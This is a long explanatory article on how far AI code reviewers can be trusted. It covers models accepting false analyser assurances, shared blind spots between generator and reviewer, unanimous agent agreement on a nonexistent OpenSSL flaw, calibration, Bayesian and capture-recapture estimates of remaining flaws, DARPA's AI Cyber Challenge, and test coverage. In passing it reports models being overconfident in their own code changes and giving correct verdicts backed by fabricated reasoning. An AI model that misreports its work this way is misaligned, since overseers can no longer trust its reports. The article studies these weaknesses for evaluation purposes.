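Many review systems give a language model the output of a conventional analyser, which may include assurances ("this index is checked before use") as well as warnings. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models notice when such notes are false. They took pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a known vulnerability and one repaired, and attached notes from an analyser they had built. They then falsified some of the notes, giving vulnerable functions a false assurance that the missing check existed, with a line number for it, and repaired functions a false alarm that an existing check was missing. A model could refute either by reading the function. The study covered 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations.

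The models trusted false assurances much more than false alarms. With true notes, DeepSeek's chat model flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions. With false assurances about the same operations, it flagged 64%. False alarms had the opposite effect from the one they argued for: the model correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms. The alarm sent it to the operation in question, where it found the check. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. (Both are probably underestimates, because Liu and Gao counted them by searching for telltale phrases.)

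In their first four configurations, the researchers had noticed that false assurances misled models more than false alarms did. Before testing seven new models, they wrote down a prediction that this would happen again and fixed their analysis, and the prediction held. On average, false assurances made the new models 11 percentage points more likely to call a vulnerable function safe, while false alarms made them 6 points less likely to call a repaired one vulnerable. False assurances lowered detection by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly reduce any configuration's accuracy. Kimi K2.6 was the exception to the pattern because it called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes said.

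Liu and Gao think a model looks for a check when told it is missing, but stops looking when told it is present. The effect could also arise because finding a check that exists is easier than establishing that there is none. To separate the two explanations, they asked the DeepSeek model to verify each note in a separate request. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it had been able to check most of the assurances but hadn't done so. The second explanation probably still accounts for part of the effect, because the model refuted every false claim about 48 of 57 repaired functions, but about only 36 of their 57 vulnerable counterparts.

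Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that wording, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could be chance. Printing the cited line of code next to the false note made no difference, even though the line contradicted the note. The separate check did help when the model then saw a list of the notes that the code contradicted, raising detection on new functions from 54% to 66%. A model from Alibaba gained half as much, which could also be chance.

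Liu and Gao invented the false notes, so their figures show how a false assurance affects a model that receives it. The harm in practice depends on how often real analysers issue false assurances, which the study did not measure.

### When related models write and review the code

Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. If that model treats an unsafe library call as safe, it may write the call and then approve it.

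Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this. The reviewer they tested caught a larger share of known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex. When they cut the computation per review, its results also fell faster on Codex's code. Developers changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on Codex's.

A shared blind spot would produce these differences, but there are other explanations. For example, the bugs left in Codex's code may be harder to spot. The test also can't include the worst case, a flaw that every generation of the model overlooks, because its known bugs are ones that an earlier OpenAI reviewer reported and a person confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues judge the reviewer to be similarly effective on both kinds of code, but concede that nobody has a clean, direct way to measure this.

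The evidence is mixed on whether models favour their own code, which is a different problem from a shared blind spot. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether proposed code changes were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex was 23 percentage points more confident in its own changes than in those from another company's model, but Gemini 3 Pro was 19 points more confident in GPT's changes than in its own.

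A reviewer from a different model family can catch errors that the first family misses, but it may also make the same mistakes. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for flaws in widely used software, in which teams of AI agents proposed flaws and tried to refute one another. Agents from Anthropic's Claude family did most of the work. In a small sample of 19 fixes that they had approved, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 that further Claude agents had not caught. But in the six-model test by Hu and colleagues, models from six companies all missed the same 37 vulnerabilities and all wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions.

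### Agreement on a flaw that did not exist

Agarwal's agents once agreed on a vulnerability that didn't exist. They reported a "padding oracle" in the decryption code of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses. In a padding oracle attack, someone sends many altered messages and watches how the program responds. Correctly encrypted data includes filler bytes, called padding, in a fixed format. If the program responds differently when the padding happens to be correct, the attacker can gradually work out the message's contents.

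Agarwal writes in his introduction that all of the more than 80 agents in that search endorsed the flaw, but in his detailed account he writes that ten assigned reviewers, including a senior arbiter, confirmed it unanimously. The agents had all assumed that valid padding means the program has recovered the real key. When an altered message has valid padding, the program recovers a wrong key, a later integrity check fails, and the result looks the same as for invalid padding. Another agent, starting fresh, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing.

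This false alarm shows that ten reviewers can agree because they share one mistaken assumption. Ten reviewers could just as easily call vulnerable code safe if they all wrongly assumed that some check always runs. That mistake would be harder to correct, because there would be no specific flaw to test and the agreement would give everyone a reason to stop looking. Because this case was a false alarm, it doesn't show how often unanimous clean verdicts are wrong.

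Agarwal also reports a case in the other direction. Agents had found a calculation that could overflow in lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices. Reviewers unanimously rejected the finding because they believed that triggering the overflow took at least 174 MB of data, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Another agent, told to look for ways the flaw might matter, found a 4.8 KB trigger. The flaw now has an official identifier, CVE-2026-41254. The reviewers knew about the overflow and dismissed it, so even this is not quite a wrong clean verdict.

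Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any code existed, whether an agent would succeed at each of 100 difficult programming tasks. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models were told to look for bugs in finished work, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared answers were correct. Most attempts at the tasks failed, but the models had all been optimistic in their first predictions.

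### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Someone who doubts a verdict may read its explanation. In the manual check by Hu and colleagues, about 60% of correct verdicts on vulnerabilities had explanations containing fabricated or unverifiable claims.

They illustrate this with a short C function that removes an entry from a cache. It calls a helper that deletes the entry from an index but doesn't free its memory. An outdated comment suggests that the helper frees the entry too. Further down, the function frees the entry and then reads its name for a log message, which is a use after free. The model correctly reported a use after free, but it relied on the comment and flagged a line where the memory was still valid. Repairing that line would leave the real flaw in place, as with CodeRabbit's misplaced objections.

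Hu and colleagues built a system called VERA to check explanations in bulk. It makes a model fill in a structured record that lists the relevant variables, every operation that allocates, frees or uses memory, the paths through the function, and the verdict. Conventional code then compares most of the record with the program. Errors were as common when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect. Models got the effect or order of a memory operation wrong in 39% of cases in both groups. They failed the check for agreement between verdict and analysis in 64% of the correct cases and 59% of the incorrect ones.

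VERA probably makes the reasoning look worse than it is, because it marks a record as faulty for leaving out an operation even if the conclusion doesn't depend on that operation. But this less easily explains why, in 32% of pairs, the records for the vulnerable function and its repaired version contained exactly the same kinds of error. Hu and colleagues conclude that models often respond to how code looks. If a model calls a function safe because it resembles safe code, the verdict may well be right, but the model could have given the same verdict if the crucial check were missing.

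### Does stated confidence match the results?

A reviewer could make up for many of these problems by stating how confident it is, provided its confidence is calibrated. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, if C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, perfect calibration means that P(Z = 1 | C = c) = c for every confidence level c.

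Researchers usually measure the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A model that is always 100% confident but right only 20% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.8.

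Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has no calibration error if it gives its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer. In the earlier made-up example, 154 of 170 clean verdicts were right. A reviewer that attached "91% sure" to each of them would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the identical scores wouldn't show which verdicts to check again.

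Kaddour and colleagues came closest to measuring a code reviewer's confidence. Each model wrote code changes for the same 100 tasks, and a second agent running on that model then estimated the probability that each change was correct. The second agent could read the repository but not run tests.

| Model | Average estimate | Actually correct | Chance of rating a correct change above an incorrect one |
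|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

A coin toss would score 50% in the last column, so the estimates barely separated good changes from bad ones. They were also far too high. Newer models have replaced all three, and these tasks were hard, so the gap may differ in size for routine reviews.

Asking the reviewing agent to find bugs before giving its estimate reduced the overconfidence. In one task, the ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in a one-line fix that turned out to fail. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the new field, and was only 25% confident. Claude's calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.24, and its estimates appeared to fall further for bad changes than for good ones, though the sample was too small to be sure. GPT's estimates fell by about the same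 amount for both, so it sounded less sure without getting better at telling good changes from bad ones.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) reports how often three older or smaller models were at least 80% confident that their own code was secure when it was insecure or didn't work. On short, self-contained Python tasks, this happened with 9% to 17% of outputs, depending on the model. (Another set of figures in the paper gives 18% to 38%.) On repairs to real projects with many files, it happened with 70% to 83%. The two sets of tasks differ in more than size, but the models' confidence clearly did not fall with their success rate.

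These figures are for the confidence a model states when asked. Researchers can also measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the two measures as interchangeable. In the short Python tasks, GPT-4o-mini's calibration error was about 0.46 for stated confidence and 0.8 for word probabilities.

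Developers can correct a model's confidence estimates by rescaling them against known results. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT and cut the calibration error to 0.01, though rescaling can't separate good changes from bad ones if the original estimates didn't. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports lower errors across 14 models when confidence scores are finer-grained than a single score for the whole output. Rescaling requires answers already marked right or wrong. Tests can do the marking for code changes with a known purpose, but verdicts that code in live use is clean are seldom marked.

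## How much should a clean review change the odds?

A reviewer's past results can show how much to trust a clean verdict, even if its stated confidence is uninformative. The calculation takes three numbers: how likely the code was to contain a flaw before the review (the prior), how often the reviewer reports a problem when code is flawed, and how often it does so when code is sound.

Suppose 30% of a team's changes contain a flaw. The reviewer catches 60% of those and raises false alarms on 10% of the sound changes. Out of 1,000 changes, 300 are flawed, and the reviewer flags 180 of them and passes 120. Of the 700 sound changes, it flags 70 and passes 630. So it gives 750 clean verdicts, and 120 of them, or 16%, are wrong.

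This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the prior, r the recall and f the share of sound code that draws a false alarm, then

P(flaw | clean verdict) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the review, the odds of a flaw are 30 to 70, or 0.43. A clean verdict multiplies them by (1 − r) / (1 − f), here 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44, giving odds of 0.19, or a probability of 16%. The multiplier depends only on the reviewer. A clean verdict is strong evidence when the multiplier is close to 0 and worthless when it is 1. The multiplier can also exceed 1, as it did in Jin and Chen's tests for the Llama model, which approved faulty programs more often than correct ones.

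Here is the chance of a flaw after a clean verdict for other priors and recalls, with false alarms still at 10%:

| Prior | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 25% | 16% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 54% | 40% | 14% |

A clean verdict from the same reviewer can leave a 2% or a 40% risk of a flaw, depending on how likely the code was to have one before the review. Teams rarely know this prior. They can estimate it from the share of past changes that later needed a repair, but that leaves out flaws nobody has noticed yet. If they know the reviewer's error rates, they can also calculate it from the share of changes the reviewer flags. In the example, the reviewer flags 25% of changes, so the prior is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 30%.

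The multiplier also differs between kinds of flaw. The agent that Xiong and Zhang tested on scanner warnings dismissed 1.1% of real SQL injection flaws and 84.5% of real weak-hashing flaws. If its average false-alarm rate of 6.3% applies to both kinds, a dismissal lowers a 30% risk of SQL injection to about 0.5%, but a 30% risk of weak hashing only to 28%.

### How many flaws remain in a whole codebase

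A large program can contain many flaws, so its owner needs to know how many remain. A simple model assumes that flaws occur rarely and independently throughout the code. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k flaws is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, where λ is the average number. Suppose codebases of a certain size average 10 flaws, and a review finds each flaw independently with probability 90%.

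The missed flaws are also rare and independent, but ten times rarer than the original flaws, so their number follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1. The chance that none remains is e^(−1), or 37%. The chance that exactly one remains is also 37%, and the chance that two or more remain is 26%. Recall of 90% would be excellent by the standards of the studies above, yet the owner of this codebase would be wrong to call it free of flaws nearly two times out of three. To be 99% sure that no flaws remain, the owner would need a review with 99.9% recall. For a program with 300 flaws on average, a review with 90% recall leaves an average of 30, and the chance that it leaves none is about one in ten trillion.

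In this model, the number of flaws a review finds doesn't help predict the number it misses. One flaw remains on average whether the review finds 15 or none, because the average of 10 flaws per codebase is taken as known. Suppose instead that half of all codebases average 2 flaws and the other half average 18. If the review finds 15, the code is almost certainly from the worse half and 1.8 flaws remain on average, but if it finds none, the code is almost certainly from the better half and 0.2 remain. A clean review is then evidence that fewer flaws remain, provided that the review worked.

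In the original model, a working reviewer would find nothing in only about one codebase in 8,100. If the reviewer fails silently once in 1,000 runs, a report with no findings is about 89% likely to come from a failed run, which leaves all 10 or so flaws in place. An unexpectedly clean report is therefore a reason to check that the reviewer worked before relying on the result.

### What a second reviewer adds

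If two reviewers each miss 40% of flaws, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In the first example, two such clean verdicts reduce the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 8%.

Real reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose 30% of flaws are invisible to both, perhaps because the evidence is in a file neither can open. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, so each must miss one in seven of the visible flaws. Together they miss

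0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)² ≈ 31%

The second clean verdict now lowers the chance of a flaw only from 16% to about 14%, or to 13% if the reviewers also raise the same false alarms. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would lower the joint miss rate to 30.2%, and adding more such reviewers would never bring it below 30%.

If q is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular flaw, and q varies from flaw to flaw but is the same for both reviewers, the chance that both miss a flaw is the average of q², which equals the square of the average of q plus its variance. The square of the average gives the 16%, and the variance, which measures how much harder some flaws are to catch than others, adds the remaining 15 points.

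The same reasoning applies to running one model many times. A model that finds 8% of flaws per run may have an 8% chance of finding each flaw on each run, in which case 28 runs find about 90% of them. Or it may find the same 8 flaws out of 100 every time, in which case 28 runs still find only 8%. Average recall is the same in both cases, but a team can tell them apart by checking whether repeated runs find the same flaws.

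### Planting bugs to measure recall

All of this requires knowing the reviewer's recall. A team can measure it by planting flaws, called seeded bugs, in its own code. If the team plants 20 and the reviewer finds 16, the estimated recall is 80%. If the reviewer also finds 12 real flaws, the team can estimate that the code has about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real flaws, of which about 3 are still unfound.

The idea came from radar, where operators who watched a screen for eight hours for very rare aircraft lost their alertness. The system therefore showed them artificial aircraft, which also let it estimate how well they were doing. Gerald Weinberg proposed the same for programmers in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* at the start of the 1970s, and the practice became known as "bebugging". He mainly wanted to train programmers and counter their overconfidence, since they would know that the code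 contained errors and that somebody else had put them there. Harlan Mills of IBM turned the practice into a way to estimate how many faults remain, in a 1972 report on the statistical validation of programs.

Seeding is especially useful when a review finds no real flaws, because it shows whether the reviewer was able to find any. If recall is 80% and the reviewer misses flaws independently, it would miss a single real flaw 20% of the time and both of two real flaws 4% of the time. But 20 planted bugs give only a rough estimate of recall. If the reviewer finds 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Even a reviewer that finds all 20 may not be perfect, since a reviewer with a true recall of 86% would find all 20 about one time in twenty.

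The larger problem is that planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones. If so, recall on the planted bugs overstates recall on the real ones, and the estimate of how many bugs remain is too low. If the reviewer above finds 80% of the planted bugs but only half of the real ones, the 12 real bugs it found are half of 24, so 12 remain instead of 3. A gap of this size occurred in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Two models caught every flaw made by reversing a security fix but missed more than a third of the rest, so a team that planted only reversed fixes would have measured their recall as 100%.

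Planted bugs that are harder than real ones bias the estimate the other way, which is safer for anyone relying on a clean verdict. In practice, people who plant bugs can only plant kinds they know about, so the flaws nobody has thought of are missing from the test. (Mutation testing automates the planting in order to test the tests.)

### Estimating the total from two reviewers' overlap

Capture-recapture doesn't require planting bugs. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, then catch more and count how many are marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

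Now suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are common to both. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, so its recall is probably about 50%. It found 15 flaws in all, so the total is about 30. In symbols, if A and B are the two counts and C is the overlap, the estimated total is

A × B / C = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 unfound.

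Software engineers adopted the method for inspections, in which several people read the same document or code separately. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists the two-reviewer count among the most commonly used inspection metrics. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), the method is meant to help a team decide whether it can stop inspecting or should continue, and its main drawback is that a decent estimate requires at least four inspectors.

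The calculation assumes that the code doesn't change between reviews, that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw, and that the reviewers' finds are independent. The last assumption usually fails because both reviewers find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. If the two reviewers from earlier who share a blind spot review a program with 100 flaws, each finds 60, and about 51 of those are common to both. The estimate is then 60 × 60 / 51.4 = 70, which is the number of flaws visible to them. Together they have found about 69, so by this estimate one or two flaws remain, but there are actually 31.

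If the reviewers specialise, the error goes in the opposite direction. When one reviewer looks only for memory errors and another looks only for missing permission checks, they find no bugs in common, so the formula divides by zero.

More elaborate versions relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), on software testing by large groups of outside workers, sorts them into four models:

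| | All testers equally good | Testers differ |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs equally easy | M0 | Mt |
| Bugs differ | Mh | Mth |

The two-reviewer formula is an Mt model because it allows one reviewer to be better than the other. The Mh models deal with the easy-bug problem by using the number of reviewers who found each flaw. A widely used one, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of unfound flaws as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number that exactly one reviewer found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. If four reviewers produce f₁ = 12 and f₂ = 6, the formula estimates that about 12 flaws remain. The estimate rises with f₁ because having many flaws that only one reviewer noticed suggests that the reviewers missed many others. It tends to be too low, and it can't account for flaws that every reviewer is sure to miss.

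None of these versions gives an estimate when both reviewers return a clean verdict, because A, B and C are all zero. The code could be sound, or it could have flaws that neither reviewer can detect.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

These methods are hard to check on ordinary software because nobody knows the true number of flaws. A contest with planted flaws avoids this problem. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older tools to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source programs without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' records and the teams' code. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

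The organisers used 63 vulnerabilities in C and Java programs. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on past flaws without copying them, so that a model could not have read the answers in training. A few were real flaws found during preparation. Systems could earn points for other tasks, such as repairing flaws and judging whether bug reports were valid, but to get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program misbehave.

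DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43. Carney's results slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give 54 of 70 (77%), which some accounts may still repeat, but the organisers later established that there had been only 63. DARPA's article describes the 68% patching rate as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the 54 they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 22 of 59 (37%).

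The final also provides a check on capture-recapture. Zhang and colleagues compared the AI systems with plain fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 flaws, and the AI systems found 22 that it could not. If DARPA's count of 54 found by the AI systems covers the same flaws, the overlap is 54 − 22 = 32, and the estimated total is 54 × 34 / 32, or about 57. That is only 6 below the true total of 63, but the two methods had already found 56 between them, so the estimate implied about one remaining flaw when there were seven.

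The estimate was low because, as expected, the two searches were far from independent. Nearly all the teams used fuzzing themselves, and the organisers had made some of the flaws easy for a fuzzer to find so that they could test patching. The flaws that everybody missed were hard for every system for the same reasons. Two of them, in the file-transfer program curl, could be reached only with input that had been cryptographically transformed, and the language models kept getting the transformation wrong. In a PDF library, the organisers had put six flaws behind the same entry point. Once a search hit one of the shallow flaws, the program kept timing out there and the search could not reach the deeper ones.

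Some systems also failed silently, so their lack of findings on the affected code was no evidence that it was free of flaws. Team Atlanta's system won the contest but did no work on any of the challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents in which the organisers had hidden seven flaws. Its monitoring signals suggested that it was running normally. Another team's system ran out of memory on its central machine early on and never recovered.

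The 86% figure is a poor estimate of an AI reviewer's recall. It is the combined result of seven systems, each of which found fewer flaws on its own. Every scored program came with a ready-made way to feed it inputs, and a flaw counted as found only if such an input triggered it. Of the 22 flaws that fuzzing could not reach, 15 were in challenges that told the systems which lines had recently changed. The models date from mid-2025 and are now out of date, which biases the figure low rather than high.

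The systems also found real flaws in the same programs. DARPA announced 18, while Zhang and colleagues count 25. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that advised the contest, reports that specialists it hired to check the candidates afterwards reproduced and confirmed 27. If we take the 25 and assume that recall on real flaws was also 86%, there were about 29 real flaws in the contest's 54 million lines of code, and only 4 remain. This is hard to believe, because most of the real flaws found in Java programs were cases of running out of memory or stack space, which are easy to detect in a search. The planted flaws were also all within reach of the supplied entry points, while real flaws may not be.

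Finding a flaw doesn't remove it either. Zhang and colleagues checked patches from two baseline coding agents by hand and found that 20 of 53 and 26 of 57 were faulty, although they had passed automatic checks. Some of the faulty patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place. In the Poisson example, where a review finds 9 flaws and misses one on average, if one repair in ten failed, the average number of flaws remaining would rise from 1 to 1.9, and the chance of having none left would fall from 37% to 15%.

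### Can anyone count undiscovered vulnerabilities?

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that these estimates don't work for vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, and that the question of how many remain is badly posed because there are always more. Firefox's Bobby Holley takes the opposite view, that "the defects are finite". If Spring is right, owners should rely less on finding every flaw and put more effort into quick repairs and systems that withstand an attack.

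Spring's theoretical argument starts from the halting problem. He imagines a function that labels each state of a running program as secure or not. Defining that function requires knowing how many states the program goes through, and therefore whether it ever stops. Since no method can determine that for every program, no method can list all the vulnerable states of every program. Although real computers are finite, Spring argues that a program connected to a network can go on reading and writing indefinitely. Even an isolated program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states, far too many to check.

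This shows that no general method can find every vulnerability in every program. It doesn't follow that every program has another one, as the short proof for the corrected midpoint function shows. Spring accepts that proofs can cover huge numbers of states at once, but argues that they cover particular properties of particular parts, and that flaws will persist where the parts meet. That is plausible for a browser or an operating system, but it is a judgement about how people build software, and the halting problem doesn't establish it. It is also possible to estimate how many vulnerabilities a program has without finding them all, just as ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching every one.

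Spring's objections to capture-recapture itself are more practical. One is that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. This happened in the AI Cyber Challenge. One program contained five planted overflows in a single function that differed only in their line numbers, and several systems treated them as duplicates. Another system submitted more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered one flaw. Small matching mistakes can change the estimate a lot. In the example with 20, 15 and 10, overlooking two of the ten matches raises the estimate of unfound flaws from 5 to between 10 and 11, while wrongly matching two more lowers it to 2. Seeded bugs mostly avoid this problem because the person who planted them knows which is which.

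Spring also objects, correctly, that the two searches are not independent, but statisticians usually know the direction of the resulting error. When both searches favour the same easy flaws, the estimate is too low, as it was in DARPA's final, so it can still serve as a rough minimum. This helps someone deciding whether to keep searching, since code with an estimated 50 flaws remaining is not ready. But anyone relying on a clean verdict needs a maximum, which can't be calculated from the overlap between reviewers without an assumption about the flaws that none of them can see. Spring's scepticism is justified on that point, for AI reviewers as much as for fuzzers.

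His best argument may be one he makes in passing, that a vulnerability is a breach of a security policy, and policies differ between owners and change over time. A server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks is working as intended if its owner runs a public service, but is vulnerable if the owner meant it only for staff. The number of vulnerabilities can therefore rise without any change to the code, so any count has to be relative to a stated policy.

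Fuzzing researchers had already proposed a way around the problem of counting the remaining flaws. *STADS* (2018) estimates the chance that the next generated input will reveal any new behaviour, which puts an upper limit on the chance that it will reveal a new vulnerability.

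## What does high test coverage show?

Most programs come with tests, short pieces of code that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A set of tests is called a test suite, and people often summarise it by its coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. Readers can easily conclude from a report of 100% coverage that few bugs remain.

### Four kinds of coverage

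Suppose a shop charges $5 for delivery. Members and anyone with a coupon pay nothing, and everybody pays $10 extra for a parcel over 20 kg. A programmer writes this Python function:

```python
def delivery(member, coupon, weight):
    cost = 5
    if member or coupon:
        cost = 0
    if weight > 20:
        cost = cost * 3
    return cost
```

The function has a bug, because it triples the cost of a heavy parcel instead of adding $10. An ordinary customer pays $15 either way, but a member with a heavy parcel pays nothing instead of $10.

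Programmers measure coverage in several ways:

| Coverage | What the tests must do | Tests that are enough here |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Run every line | A member with 25 kg |
| Branch | Make each "if" come out both true and false | A member with 5 kg; an ordinary customer with 25 kg |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome of its "if" by itself | An ordinary customer with 25 kg; a member with 5 kg; a coupon holder with 5 kg |
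| Path | Take every route through the function | Free and paid delivery, each with 5 kg and with 25 kg |

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. The condition "member or coupon" is false for the ordinary customer, true for the member because of membership alone, and true for the coupon holder because of the coupon alone.

The tests listed for branch coverage and MC/DC all pass, so they miss the bug. The single test for statement coverage, the weakest of the four kinds, catches it because it happens to combine a member with a heavy parcel. A stricter kind of coverage usually requires more tests, but those tests can still miss a bug.

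Full path coverage requires a test of free delivery for a heavy parcel, so it would expose this bug. But it is rarely achievable in real programs, because each independent "if" doubles the number of paths, and 30 in a row give over a billion. A loop that repeats up to 100 times and contains one "if" has about 2.5 × 10^30 paths, and a loop with no limit has infinitely many. Even full path coverage could miss an error in how the function treats a parcel of exactly 20 kg, because tests with parcels of 5 kg and 25 kg are enough to take every path.

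### Full coverage of a function that crashes

This function averages a list of numbers:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A test checking that average([1, 2, 3]) equals 2 passes and gives 100% coverage of all four kinds, since the function has one line, no conditions and one path. But the function crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero.

The programmer forgot to check for an empty list, and coverage can't reveal this because it counts only code that exists. CodeRabbit had the same difficulty with missing checks. If the programmer adds the check, coverage even gets worse:

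```python
def average(numbers):
    if len(numbers) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The old test runs only two of these three lines, so fixing the bug lowers statement coverage from 100% to 67% until someone adds a test for the empty list.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If tests run 60% of a program's lines, the other 40% is untested, and any bug there could still be present. High coverage shows only that tests ran the code on certain values and that the oracle, which is whatever decides whether a run went wrong, reported no failure. A test that calls average([1, 2, 3]) and ignores the result gives the same coverage as one that checks it, but would still pass if the function returned 7.

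### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails on a changed copy, called a mutant, the tests have "killed" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Here are four mutants of the delivery function, run against the three MC/DC tests:

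| Change | What the tests show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "or" becomes "and" | The member pays $5 instead of $0 | Killed |
| "cost = 0" becomes "cost = 1" | The member pays $1 instead of $0 | Killed |
| "* 3" becomes "/ 3" | The ordinary customer pays $1.67 instead of $15 | Killed |
| "> 20" becomes ">= 20" | No difference | Survives |

The score is 75%. The surviving mutant shows that no test uses a parcel of exactly 20 kg. If the programmer adds such a test for an ordinary customer, who should pay $5, the mutant fails it by charging $15, and the score rises to 100%.

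Unlike coverage, a mutation score depends on the oracle. Tests that ignore the results kill only mutants that crash or never finish. But the score measures whether tests would detect a change to the existing code, and that code may already be wrong. The four tests now kill all four mutants, but the code still has the bug that gives members free delivery on heavy parcels.

Some mutants can't be killed because the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing the condition to "at least 10" makes no difference. No general method can recognise every such "equivalent" mutant, so somebody has to examine the surviving mutants by hand or make an assumption about them.

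### Does coverage predict how many bugs tests find?

To find out, Inozemtseva and Holmes took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' tests, then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

When suites of all sizes were compared together, those with higher coverage tended to kill more mutants. For statement coverage, Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.81 and 0.95 in every program. But bigger suites tend both to cover more code and to kill more mutants. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation fell to roughly zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times. For Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still high enough to be useful.

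Branch coverage and a close relative of MC/DC predicted test effectiveness little better than statement coverage did. US aviation rules require MC/DC for the most critical software in aircraft, and Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that this may raise costs without improving quality. Their data only weakly supports this, because few of their random suites came near the full coverage the rules require. They also assumed that any mutant the developers' whole suite failed to kill was equivalent to the original program. This excluded 35% of the mutants for Apache POI, some of which were probably mistakes that the tests would miss.

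*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014), presented at the same conference, seemed to contradict them. It compared about 250 Java projects, using each project's own tests. Statement coverage predicted the share of killed mutants well, and better than branch or path coverage did. Adding the number of tests to the calculation did not improve the prediction. The two studies addressed different questions, though. A developer usually has one suite and wants to know whether it is any good, which is closer to comparing projects, as Gopinath and colleagues did, than to comparing random samples of one project's tests.

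Gopinath and Holmes later joined six other researchers to resolve the disagreement. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020) argues against comparing random suites of a fixed size. Programmers add a test because it does something new, not at random, so coverage and the number of tests grow together. It is then unclear which of the two explains the bugs found, and holding one fixed will make the other look less important.

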